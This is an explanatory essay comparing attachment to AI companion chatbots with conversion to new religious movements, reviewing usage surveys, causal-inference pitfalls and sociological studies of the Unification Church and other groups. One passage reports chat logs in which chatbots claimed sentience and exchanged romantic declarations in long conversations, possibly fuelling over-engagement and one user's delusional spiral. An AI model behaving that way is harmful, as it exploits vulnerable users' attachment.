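# Do AI Companions Draw People Away from Others the Way Religious Conversion Can?

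## What AI companions are and what the comparison with conversion claims

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some services, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist mainly for this purpose. Many people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way, and the term covers those chatbots when they do.

Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied how people join new religious movements, the neutral name for groups that outsiders often call cults. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) set out seven conditions for conversion to one such group. Two concern relationships: the newcomer forms an emotional tie to a member, and attachments to people outside the group are absent or lose their influence. The comparison with AI companions puts the chatbot in the member's place and claims that a user grows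 attached to it, withdraws from other people, and comes to see the world differently. Each step is plausible, but it is easy to mistake evidence of one step for evidence of the next.

### Who uses AI companions

On dedicated companion apps, the relationship is part of the product. David Adam's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes how users pick a ready-made character or design their own, and write it a backstory. For a fee, typically $10 to $20 a month, they can also adjust its looks, traits and sometimes its voice. Replika also let users choose the type of relationship, but charged for some, such as partner or spouse.

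General-purpose assistants offer no such menu, yet most people who seek companionship from AI use them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before running an experiment on them. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used AI designed for companionship. Heavy users of AI were eleven times more likely than others to have sought these conversations, so companionship may often grow out of ordinary use.

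Gallup, the polling company, and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab found the same share among young people. They surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if every respondent without such a friend used a companion, they would be only about a fifth of users. The percentages are a rough guide to young people at large, because the researchers used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026).

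Estimates of how many Americans use AI companions depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues polled 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% said they use them for companionship, according to the breakdown in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports survey results showing that 27% of American internet users have social interactions with ChatGPT and similar systems. Few people seem to describe their own use as companionship, while many more report having personal conversations with chatbots. Findings about "companion users" can therefore concern 4% of adults or 27% of internet users, and the smaller group is probably more attached.

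### Conversion, recruitment and brainwashing

Lofland and Stark used the term "conversion" for giving up one ordered view of the world for another. They did not apply it to believers who grow more fervent about a doctrine they already accept. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) described the change as one in how converts talk and reason, including how they talk about themselves. Conversion in this sense involves both a new view of the world and a new description of oneself.

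Recruitment is less than conversion, since a person can join a group and take part in its activities without adopting its outlook. In the brainwashing theory of conversion, outside techniques overpower a passive person who would otherwise have found the new beliefs distasteful. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, wrote that most scholars who had done research on the topic saw their results as contradicting this theory. The comparison with chatbots does not depend on it, because a person can choose to open an app, enjoy the conversation, and still be changed by it.

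### Three claims to test separately

The comparison contains three claims: that users form an emotional bond with the chatbot, that their ties to other people weaken because of it, and that their beliefs and identity change. Any of these could hold without the others. For example, a widower may be fond of a chatbot but still phone his daughter as often as before and keep the same beliefs.

The best evidence that users have bonded with a chatbot is how they react when it changes or disappears, followed by what they report feeling. Frequent use doesn't establish a bond, since people open a weather app every morning without caring about it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one, and 38% agreed that they would feel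 a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. On a separate question, 36% said they would not miss talking to it about personal matters at all. Those answers concern an imagined loss, but some users faced a real one in 2023, when the companion app Soulmate shut down and dozens of them contacted the communication researcher Jaime Banks. Banks told Scientific American of "deep grief" among people who knew that their companion was not a person, so users can form a bond without being confused about what the chatbot is.

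The claim that AI companions draw users away from other people is harder to establish because it is about cause. Evidence would have to show that a user's contact with friends, closeness to them or willingness to ask them for help fell after the user started using a chatbot, and fell more than it would have otherwise. A stated preference does not show this. In the American survey, 11% preferred talking to their AI companion over talking to friends or family, but some of them may have disliked talking to their family long before they used a chatbot.

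A user's loneliness is not evidence that a companion has drawn them away from other people. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others, but Gault quoted the researchers' warning that they could not determine the cause from their data. Loneliness may drive young people to chatbots, the chatbots may affect their social lives, or something else may explain the link. If isolated people are more likely to take up companions, which is called selection, that alone can produce a large difference between users and non-users. Suppose that companions make no one lonelier, and that 20 people in a group of 100 are lonely. If half of those 20 and a quarter of the other 80 take up a companion, there will be 30 users, 10 of them lonely, and 70 non-users, 10 of them also lonely. Loneliness will then be more than twice as common among the users (33%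 against 14%).

Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. In Gallup's data, young people with no friendships of any kind stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. Teenagers without such an adult might well turn to a chatbot for advice.

Even proof that people who use AI companions have less contact with others would not show why. One possible reason is displacement, in which time or requests for help go to the machine instead of to people, without anyone changing their mind about anything. A user may spend an hour with a chatbot instead of with friends, or ask ChatGPT a question they would otherwise have asked a sister. Television can also displace time with people. For the comparison with conversion to hold, the attachment itself must make the user value other people's company less or give their objections less weight.

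A change of belief needs its own evidence. Lofland and Stark separated "verbal" converts, who sincerely professed the doctrine but took no active part, from "total" converts, who also acted on it, for example by giving time and money. Snow and Machalek proposed four signs that a researcher can listen for: converts retell their past as a time of error, explain events of all kinds by a single scheme, reject comparisons between their new outlook and any other, and carry the role of convert into every part of life. By that standard, a user who now thinks chatbots might be conscious has changed an opinion, possibly an important one, but has not converted. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) uses the term "alternation" for changes in between, where a person modifies an existing outlook instead of replacing it.

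A few users have gone well beyond adopting a new opinion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes one who, after long conversations with a chatbot about supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet. That looks much more like a new identity, but a single case doesn't show how many users follow the same path or what part the chatbot played.

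### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

In a field study, researchers spend months or years among the people they describe. Lofland and Stark observed their group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown an interest without converting. Such studies can reveal the order of events and mechanisms that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. They provide weaker evidence about cause, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done had they never met the group. Researchers may also be tempted to treat all members as alike. Greil and Rudy pointed to a study of a fundamentalist Christian group in which only about half of the supposed converts had drastically changed their behaviour.

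A randomised trial addresses selection by assigning treatments by chance, so lonely people end up in each arm in similar numbers. A later difference between the arms, if it is larger than luck would produce, therefore comes from the treatment. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot, which isolates the effect of the warmth. To learn whether having a chatbot at all weakens friendships, researchers need a group that goes without one. They may also need a longer trial, because friendships can take years to fade and Kirk and colleagues' main trial ran for four weeks, with conversations of five to ten minutes each weekday. And people who chat because a researcher asked them to may respond differently from people who go looking for comfort.

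Panel studies can track longer spans because they ask the same people the same questions several times over months or years. If heavier chatbot use in one round predicts fewer friends in the next, while having few friends does not predict heavier use, selection becomes a less likely explanation. This order does not prove that chatbot use caused the loss of friends, because something else, such as a divorce, might lead someone to start using a chatbot in March and to lose friends by June. A survey that questions each person only once, as Gallup's did, cannot show which change came first.

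Conversation logs record exactly what the user and chatbot wrote, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, occurred much more often in longer conversations. The researchers concluded that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", and logs alone can't establish which. Because all 19 users had reported harm, the sample can't be used to estimate how common such exchanges are. Logs also include friends and relatives only as the user describes them, which limits what they can show about whether chatbots draw people away from others.

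Personal accounts, such as interviews, forum posts and court statements, give the fullest picture of what an attachment felt like and how it affected a household. But the people who give them are self-selected, a problem the psychologist Rose Guingrich also raised with Scientific American about simple surveys of companion users. They may also reinterpret the past. Snow and Machalek found that converts revise their life stories to fit their new outlook and often describe the years before conversion more negatively; one couple who had joined a Buddhist movement came to see their earlier happy marriage as an illusion. Devoted chatbot users who say their friends never really understood them may be doing the same thing, as may former users who now blame the chatbot for every friendship that lapsed.

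## How people joined a new religious movement: the Lofland and Stark study

Lofland and Stark studied the first American members of the Unification Church, a Korean movement whose followers the press later called Moonies. In their paper they called the group the "Divine Precepts", after its doctrine, and gave its members false names. The founder had declared himself "Lord of the Second Advent" and taught that the world would return to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Young Oon Kim, a former professor from Seoul who is called Miss Lee in the paper, brought this message to a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959. Her early public talks won no converts, according to Everton (2013), in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* In two years she gained five committed followers, mostly through friendships. The group moved to a large West Coast city in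 December 1960, after two of the women deserted their husbands and children and caused a local outcry.

Members typically lived together, pooled their wages from menial jobs and spent their free time looking for recruits. By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts, most of them white, Protestant and under 35. They had complete information on 15, and nothing they knew about the other six contradicted their model.

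### A funnel with seven conditions

Lofland and Stark described conversion to the group as a funnel. The members hoped to convert all of America, so in principle everyone in the country was a potential recruit, and each condition reduced the number who remained. Lofland and Stark held that all seven conditions were necessary for full conversion and that together they were sufficient. The conditions did not have to arise in a fixed order. For example, a friendship might be ten years old and begin to matter only when the friend joined.

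Three of the conditions are predispositions, which people had before they met the group. One is tension, a lasting and acutely felt gap between the life a person wanted and the one they had. Elmer, who worked in a plywood factory, thought of himself as an intellectual and an inventor but had failed at college twice. Minnie Mae wanted to go dancing, while her husband preferred television and fishing. Lofland and Stark thought that such troubles were not unusual and that many people had worse ones, but that the converts felt theirs more sharply and for longer. This is hard to verify because converts reinterpret their past.

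The converts also looked to religion to solve their problems. Other people with similar troubles might have turned to psychiatry or radical politics, but the converts knew little about either. One former soldier never chose between religion and psychiatry, and alternated between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital.

The remaining predisposition was seeking, which meant that the converts had found ordinary churches inadequate, thought of themselves as searching for a better religious answer, and acted on it. One man, for example, attended Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening. The converts already believed that spirits intervene in the material world and that every person exists for a purpose. Their beliefs matched the group's only in these general ways. Most had expected a vague "New Age" to arrive gradually, and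 became convinced of a sudden end only when they converted.

The four situational conditions concern the timing of the encounter and what happened after it. The first is a turning point, when a person's old course of life had ended or was about to end. Elmer had just gone back to his parents' farm after failing at college for the second time. His workmate Merwin had gone bankrupt after the city condemned a house he had bought to rent to students. Turning points like these loosened old obligations and gave people a reason and an opportunity to do something new. The other three conditions are an emotional bond with a member, outside ties that are absent or neutralised, and intensive interaction with the group.

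All fifteen complete cases fit the model, but researchers can use converts only to check whether its conditions are necessary. A single convert who lacked one would refute the model. To show that the conditions are sufficient, researchers have to look for people who met all of them and still didn't join. Pitchford, Bader and Stark (2001) later admitted in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* that Lofland and Stark had relied on narrative field notes and collected far too little information about people who spent time with the group but never joined. As a result, the two could not test their explanation as thoroughly as they would have liked. In *Conversion*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, James Richardson calls theirs the most cited model in the field, though later tests found serious problems, especially with the predispositions.

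### Attachment before agreement

Lofland and Stark found that people became attached to members while they still considered the doctrine doubtful or even "way out". In their words, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."

Miss Lee's conversion in Korea had followed this order. She was bedridden with kidney disease when her servant took her to see the founder. She recovered, and among his followers she felt as though she had come back to life, but she recalled that she "could not agree with the message intellectually". She lived in the founder's house because she enjoyed his company, and eventually decided that his message was true. Lester, a former graduate student in linguistics, later became strongly attached to her. Some weeks after turning his life over to her, he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled the doctrine with his intellect. He said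 that she kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to close the holes he had found.

Lester's case is stronger evidence than Miss Lee's because someone heard his doubts while he still had them, whereas she was looking back over several years. The five original American converts had joined before Lofland and Stark began observing in 1962, so the paper's account of their conversions also relies on memory, along with interviews with people who knew them. Relying on memory is a particular problem here because, as Pitchford and colleagues warned, converts' testimonies tend to stress the search for truth and leave out the part that friends played. But Miss Lee's account goes against that tendency, and a missionary has little reason to invent a period in which she liked the people and doubted the message.

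Many of the bonds existed before the conversions. Miss Lee first won over a housewife named Bertha, who spent her days with two neighbours, Minnie Mae and Alice. Alice was married to Merwin, who worked with Elmer. Once Bertha began to espouse Miss Lee's views, each of the others had a friend, or a friend of a friend, in the group.

Other bonds formed almost at once. A young housewife at a religious retreat saw Lester across a class and felt that he was her brother, although they had never met. She broke a rule of silence to find him, and he took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was on earth. Lester had gone to the retreat to meet potential converts while posing as a fellow seeker, which was the group's main method of recruiting. Her feelings could be sincere even though he had come to recruit. Lofland and Stark also mention quite a few attractions between members and outsiders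 that did not lead to conversion.

### How outside ties lost their hold

In the model, a bond with a member leads to conversion only if nobody outside the group exerts enough influence against it. Most converts had nobody in a position to do that. A few, whom Lofland and Stark call "social atoms", had recently moved or had fallen out with distant families, and knew hardly anyone nearby. More often, converts had acquaintances, but none close enough to notice the conversion or feel entitled to intervene. Lester, for example, was well known and appreciated in local religious groups but had no personal friends in them. Many of the friends converts did have were also religious seekers, and encouraged them to investigate further.

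Most of the isolation therefore came before conversion. Lofland and Stark wrote that converts could "fall out of relatively conventional society unnoticed" because so little tied them to it. The group took in people with weak outside ties much more often than it weakened strong ones, so the original model already contains the selection problem that complicates research on AI companions. The clearest exceptions are the two women who deserted their husbands and children. They had close ties, although the wives in that circle had complained a good deal about their husbands before converting.

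Some converts were close to people who would have objected, but they heard no objections because those people lived far away or had not been told. A German immigrant in his early thirties was strongly attached to his mother in Germany. He did not tell her about the group while he was considering it, so she had no chance to argue with him when he still had doubts. He waited until months after he had firmly accepted its doctrine to write to her, and she disowned him because of his conversion.

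Members also had a way of explaining objections. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma sent his family a long letter about the movement. His mother eventually replied, calling him a fanatic and hoping that time would show him the "fruitlessness" of his choice. He wrote that this was at first the deepest hurt he had ever experienced. Then he remembered that other members had faced similar rejection, that their Master had too, and that Miss Lee had taught that the road grows harder as one approaches God. He came to treat his mother's letter as evidence that he was on the right path.

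A parent can't argue someone who reasons like this out of a belief by objecting more forcefully, because he will see a harsher letter as a harder test and therefore as better proof. The soldier was hurt by his mother's letter because he still cared about her, so her influence had weakened more than his affection. But he had already converted when the letter arrived, so his case shows much more about how a believer can hold on to a new faith than about how he acquired it.

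The outcome was uncertain when someone outside the group was close to the recruit, nearby, and aware of what was happening. A newly married student in his last year at university grew attached to Lester and Miss Lee and tentatively began to defend the doctrine. His wife tried to accept it too, but seemed nervous and even ashamed at the group's gatherings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He did not lose the last of his belief until months later.

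The student is the paper's best evidence that outside ties matter, because he had bonded with the group and accepted much of its doctrine but did not convert. His belief faded after he left, just as Lester's doubts faded after he joined. Both men chose between people first, and their opinions followed. Everton's 2013 article reports that Lofland and Stark saw a number of other people who sympathised with the doctrine but stayed out because they had many ties to people who disapproved.

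### From belief to commitment

The first six conditions were enough to make someone a verbal convert, a person who only professed belief. Lofland and Stark counted four of these. To become a total convert, a person also needed intensive interaction with committed members, meaning daily or even hourly contact.

Believers could use the doctrine to interpret even the smallest everyday event as part of a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at its centre. New members heard such interpretations repeatedly when they were with other believers. Each one pointed to the approaching end of the world and made the need to help seem more urgent. People who accepted the doctrine but spent little time with the core members did not feel this urgency, and remained what the paper calls "partisan spectators".

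Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer had all professed belief for many months without reorganising their lives around it. Then Miss Lee and Elmer moved into Alice and Merwin's house, a few dozen yards from where Minnie Mae and Bertha lived. The five now saw Miss Lee every day, and in time they gave the group all their personal and material resources. If one of them wavered, the others called it an "attack of Satan" and helped that person through it.

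This comparison is more informative than most in the paper because the same people believed both before and after the move, while the amount of contact changed. Yet Alice and Merwin presumably agreed to take Miss Lee in, perhaps because they were already becoming more committed. That explanation is less likely for the German immigrant's older sister, who left her own apartment for the group's communal home only after about 11 months of pressure. Within two months of moving, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Because she had resisted for so long, she was probably not very committed when she arrived, though the pressure itself may also have had an effect.

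### Recruitment through existing friends

Two studies published in 1980 tested the importance of personal ties on many more people. For *Networks of Faith*, Stark and the sociologist William Bainbridge obtained records of Mormon missionary work in Washington state in 1976 and 1977. Everton's 2013 article gives their results. When missionaries went door to door, one contact in a thousand led to a conversion. When a Mormon had referred the person, the rate was 7% if the missionaries didn't mention the Mormon's name and 8% if they did. When the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, the rate was close to 50%.

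That difference overstates the effect of friendship alone. Missionaries who go door to door meet everyone who answers, while people who agree to meet them at a friend's house are usually curious already. But friendship may have helped create that curiosity. The church's official magazine advised members to build close ties with non-Mormons while avoiding or playing down religion, and to bring it up only later. Lofland and Stark had observed the same order, with attachment coming before doctrine.

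David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared movements ranging from Catholic Pentecostals to the March of Dimes, a health charity. All but one had recruited more than half their members through relatives, friends and acquaintances, and several had recruited over 90% that way. The sociologists also argued that people free of competing commitments are easier to recruit. Such commitments can keep someone from joining even when nobody objects to the group. For example, a father of three may turn down an invitation because he has no free evenings.

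The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which recruited mainly from strangers in public places. McClenon wrote in *Affective Commitment* that the movement expects converts to give up the company of non-devotees. Converts name warmth and friendship among devotees as a major attraction. Joining does isolate converts from outsiders in this case, because the movement requires it. Everton argued that the rule also keeps the movement small, since members who have cut their outside ties have no outside friends left to invite.

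Recruiting people who are already isolated similarly slows a movement's growth. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark wrote that the typical convert to most new religious movements has few ties to other people, because of circumstances or personality. Such converts bring few contacts with them. To grow as quickly as Mormonism, a movement has to attract people who have friends and relatives, and then convert those friends and relatives too. These converts may keep most of their relationships, because the people they are close to join as well. The circle around Bertha partly fits this pattern, though the same small group also included people who left their families.

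Personal ties also affect who stays. Stark and Bainbridge studied a "doomsday" group that had formed mainly among relatives. Everton reports in *Networks and Religion* that 14% of the leaders' direct kin left, compared with 25% of members related only to the leaders' kin and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. Relatives may have been more convinced, but they also had more to lose by leaving. Pitchford and colleagues noted that members may leave when they form strong attachments outside a group or repair old ones.

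## Which parts of the conversion model survived testing

Lofland and Stark drew their seven conditions from one small group, whose members typically lived together and held beliefs that most outsiders found strange. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the conditions on a much larger and more conventional movement, Nichiren Shoshu of America. Its followers chanted to a small sacred scroll and hoped to change the world by persuading others to chant. They did not have to live together, and the movement worked hard to appear respectable.

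Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert, going to meetings about three nights a week. He and Phillips also used interviews with 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. The newspaper existed partly to attract recruits, so the testimonies come mostly from committed members and present the movement favorably.

### A Buddhist movement in America

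The three predispositions did badly when tested. Converts recalled an average of three problems each from before they joined, and 69% recalled a spiritual problem such as a lack of purpose. But in a 1957 survey of American adults, about 41% reported problems in their marriages and 75% in raising their children, so Snow and Phillips could not tell whether converts had suffered more than other people. Some converts said they had not noticed any problems until they began to chant, so those problems can't have been their reason for joining. One man had thought he was a saint, but soon after he began chanting he discovered "what a rotten person I was".

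Only 22% of the 330 testimonies with enough detail came from people who had looked to religion for answers beforehand, and Snow and Phillips classed the same 22% as seekers. A larger share, 35%, had turned to things like drugs, diet or exercise. Greil and Rudy objected that Snow and Phillips were unlikely to find a prior leaning towards the movement's ideas with these measures. For example, someone can be curious about Buddhism without having tried other religions first.

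Research that follows conversion as it happens gives that objection some support. In *Becoming Believers* (Smith and Stewart, 2011), a researcher joined five newcomers to a spiritualist group and took part in its activities for 18 months. Smith and Stewart concluded that most of the hard work of conversion happens before any formal contact with someone who promotes the belief. One of the five, who was raised Baptist, arrived believing that "there must be something else". But these newcomers had answered newspaper advertisements or followed friends' recommendations, so they were probably more interested in spiritualism than most people are.

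Turning points were hard to identify. In 72% of the testimonies, converts mentioned an event that might qualify, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, but almost any life contains something that a convert could later call a turning point. Members usually reserved the term for a moment after they had joined. One young woman had hers at a convention in 1974, when the movement's leader, sitting five seats away, waved and gave her a "V" sign.

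The two conditions about contact with members held up much better. Of the 15 most active people in Snow's local chanting group, 13 had come through a spouse, relative, friend or acquaintance. The figure was 82% among the testimonies. The rest were recruited on the street, and those Snow knew seemed to convert only after growing close to someone in the group.

Each new member then had a Junior Group Leader, usually the person who had recruited them. The leader answered questions, took the newcomer out recruiting and visited them at home to help them chant. Members often heard that a newcomer who lost this link was "likely to fall away". Snow and Machalek found the same concern among eighteenth-century preachers. George Whitefield preached to crowds and moved on, while John Wesley organised his listeners into societies that met regularly. Whitefield eventually called his own people "a rope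 of sand" and admitted that Wesley had been wiser.

Snow and Phillips disagreed most sharply with the original model about outside ties. They found that converts did not need to lose these ties, and thought that conversion often strengthened them. Members learned to attribute their misfortunes to their own past actions, so they stopped blaming their parents and roommates. They also regarded every outsider as a future convert, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms.

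The evidence about converts' ties to outsiders is weaker than the evidence about their bonds with members. Snow and Phillips pointed to the 82% who joined through people they already knew, but those recruiters were already members, so the figure doesn't show what happened to friendships with people who stayed outside. For those friendships, Snow and Phillips relied largely on converts' own accounts. One woman, for example, credited chanting with improving her relationship with her roommate. Still, Snow would probably have noticed if many members had been falling out with their families.

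### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy suspected that the model fitted some kinds of group better than others. They compared all ten case studies they knew of with enough information on every condition, including the original study and Snow and Phillips's. They had little confidence in the results for tension, religious outlook and turning points, partly because converts reinterpret their pasts. Seekership appeared in six groups. The table shows their judgements on the three conditions that concern relationships.

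| Group | Stigmatised | Bonds with members | Outside ties absent or neutralised | Intensive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Church | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hare Krishna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divine Light Mission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christ Communal Organization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UFO group | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Church of the Sun | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
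| Crusade House | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Levites | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nichiren Shoshu | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mormons | No | No | No | No evidence |

Greil and Rudy concluded that bonds and intensive interaction were crucial everywhere, despite the two groups without bonds. They doubted that the study of Mormons was about conversion, since it had no evidence of changed outlooks. They wrote that the UFO group's structure and beliefs discouraged close ties, which explains why bonds were missing but not how people could join without them. Snow and Phillips had argued that joining the UFO group was not a conversion either, because recruits saw it as continuing a spiritual search they had already begun. Denying that a conversion took place is a reasonable defence, but it becomes circular if researchers decide that people who joined without making friends did not truly convert, because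 then no case can count against the claim that bonds are crucial.

The result for intensive interaction also depends on a generous reading. Members of the UFO group had little contact with one another, but Greil and Rudy counted the group as meeting this condition because it demanded that members make it the centre of everything they did.

Outside ties were absent or neutralised in all five stigmatised groups, but in only one of the other five. If stigma made no difference and six of the ten groups showed this pattern, the chance that all five stigmatised groups would be among the six is 1 in 42. That calculation assumes the classifications are correct, and Greil and Rudy admitted that many were judgement calls. The one non-stigmatised group with the pattern was the Church of the Sun, an occult group whose middle-class members seem never to have had many close ties.

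Stigma may not be the whole cause, because the same five groups also required members to change their way of life radically. A student who leaves college to work for a movement loses touch with classmates even if none of them disapproves. Communal living can't be the explanation, since only about a quarter of Divine Light Mission's members lived that way. Greil and Rudy also saw support for James Richardson and Mary Stewart's argument that cutting ties would matter only when friends and relatives were likely to oppose the new outlook. If they approved, their influence would make conversion easier.

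Kox, Meeus and Hart (1991), in *Religious Conversion of Adolescents*, tested the model on 92 young people in the Netherlands. They found that it listed the conditions for conversion fairly adequately but didn't adequately explain the process. Religious groups attracted these adolescents by giving them a satisfying circle of people and a new perspective on life that freed them from preoccupation with their own problems. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) later judged that such models had limited success in predicting who would convert.

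### How many workshop guests joined

To learn how often contact with a group leads to conversion, researchers have to count the people who don't join. Barker describes in *In God's Name* how she did this for the Unification Church, the movement that Lofland and Stark had observed in its early days, in research that became her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She studied more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential weekend workshops, and 90% of them did not join. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of the book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

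These are rates among people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church, and the rate among everyone its members approached must have been far lower. Barker also met a few members who had joined after reading the movement's scripture, without ever attending a workshop.

Barker compared the joiners with guests who did not join, and both with people of similar age and background who had no connection to the church. Her surveys covered 224 British members and 217 workshop guests, according to BRIN, an online catalogue of data on religion in Britain. The joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and often wanted a religious answer to the world's problems. She did not find them weak or especially suggestible. Sexton reports that, of the answers about ideals before joining, "'Something' but did not know what" best distinguished members. Seekership therefore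 looks more important here than it did among the American Buddhists. Greil and Rudy suggested that such differences arise because people can join a respectable group through a friend who belongs to it, but are less likely to come across a secluded one unless they are looking.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied another Unification Church workshop in 1980. Greil and Rudy report that those who joined had fewer outside affiliations and a stronger need for affiliation than those who considered joining but decided against it. Workshop participants as a group scored lower on well-being than a matched sample of non-members. Because Galanter measured well-being during the conversion process, his result is better evidence of tension than converts' later recollections.

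His result on outside affiliations supports Lofland and Stark's claim that people with ties elsewhere are harder to convert, but it does not show that joining weakened anyone's ties. As in the original study, much of the difference in isolation seems to have existed before the group could have caused it.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Barker carried out her study partly because newspapers and worried parents were saying that the church brainwashed its recruits. Barker (1986) wrote in *Religious Movements* that this idea gained much more sympathy after November 1978, when Jim Jones and over 900 of his followers died in Guyana. The experts who saw converts as helpless victims were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while sociologists generally rejected the brainwashing theory.

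The best evidence for the brainwashing side is the way the church ran its workshops. It had nearly complete control of the surroundings. Guests could rarely talk to one another without a member present, and members often accompanied them even to the bathroom. Sexton describes "bogus affection", a lack of time to reflect, and a failure to tell guests important facts about the church. Among American members, 18% admitted that they learned only after joining that it was Reverend Moon's church.

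The low rate of joining can also support this side. The church wanted people to give up their careers and spend long hours raising money in the street, so getting one guest in 25 to live like that two years after a weekend workshop is a considerable achievement. Clinicians who supported the theory, such as Stephen Ash, questioned the results of psychological tests that found little wrong with members. They believed that the groups caused a recognisable kind of mental disorder.

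Barker tested the strongest version of the theory, in which the techniques are irresistible and their effects irreversible. She counted people as choosing if they could imagine more than one future and used their past experience and values to decide between them. If the workshop alone determined the outcome, every guest should have joined. Nine in ten did not, so people could resist the techniques, and most of those who did join eventually left without outside help, so the effects could be reversed. Sexton quotes her conclusion that the truth lay "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole".

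Other critics looked at who benefited from the theory. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argued that it suited almost everyone except the movements' members, because it absolved the others of responsibility. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, noted that it also weakened the movements' claim to religious freedom, since coerced members are not freely practising a religion. These arguments help explain why the theory was popular, but they don't show that it was false. Sociologists had conflicts of interest too. Some attended conferences sponsored by the Unification Church, and Barker defended their attendance.

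Her figures rule out total control, but they don't show how much the pressure and deception added. To measure that, she would have needed to send similar people to a workshop where guests could speak freely and knew from the start who was running it. Greil and Rudy thought that converts gradually come to see the world as their new friends do, much as people do in any group they join, without any special psychological technique. On that view, keeping guests away from sceptics still matters because it determines whose opinions they hear.

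### How researchers identify a changed identity

Membership is a poor measure of how many people have converted. Greil and Rudy cite research by Robert Balch, who found that active participants in the UFO group had persistent doubts about what its leaders taught. Snow and Machalek also rejected supposed physical signs of conversion, such as a glassy stare, and were wary of public displays like speaking in tongues, which people may perform because the group expects it. They illustrated their own four signs mainly with what followers of Nichiren Shoshu said.

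Converts reinterpret their past. A 16-year-old girl said that before she joined, she had nearly flunked out of school and thought only about her boyfriend and getting high. She had once seen this as "the real cool way to be", but now it struck her as phony. The facts may be accurate, but her judgement of them had changed.

Converts also come to explain everything in the same way, settling on the cause before they look at the details. One man said that women who blame men for their troubles, prisoners who blame the system, and Russians who blame America were all wrong, because the only one at fault is "ourself". Converts to political movements often learn instead to blame the system for what they had considered personal failures.

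Converts also reject comparisons with other groups. To an outsider, the movement's way of seeking members looked much like Christian witnessing. When a new recruit said the two were just alike, a convert of several years objected that other groups pressured people, while hers performed "a great act of mercy and compassion".

The remaining sign is that converts act in that role everywhere. The movement expected its members to be "ambassadors" of its president at work, at school and at home. Even a sincere churchgoer who thinks about religion only on Sundays would not meet this standard.

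These signs are more specific than the usual description of conversion as a "radical change", but members who hear testimonies several evenings a week can learn to give one without believing all of it. The signs are therefore more convincing in casual conversation, as in the argument about witnessing, than in a newspaper that promotes the movement.

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research and found that whether conversion changes personality depends on what one means by personality. Conversion seems to have little effect on temperament or on the "Big Five", the broad traits, such as extraversion, that psychologists use to describe people, so a shy convert will probably remain shy. But it can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes and behaviour, as well as their identity and sense of what life is for.

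Most of the research they reviewed asked people to look back, or compared different people at a single point in time. Twenty-five years later, Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024) still called the evidence inconclusive in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*. They used 11 rounds of data from about 20,000 Dutch adults to follow people before, during and after a change of religion.

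### How people leave

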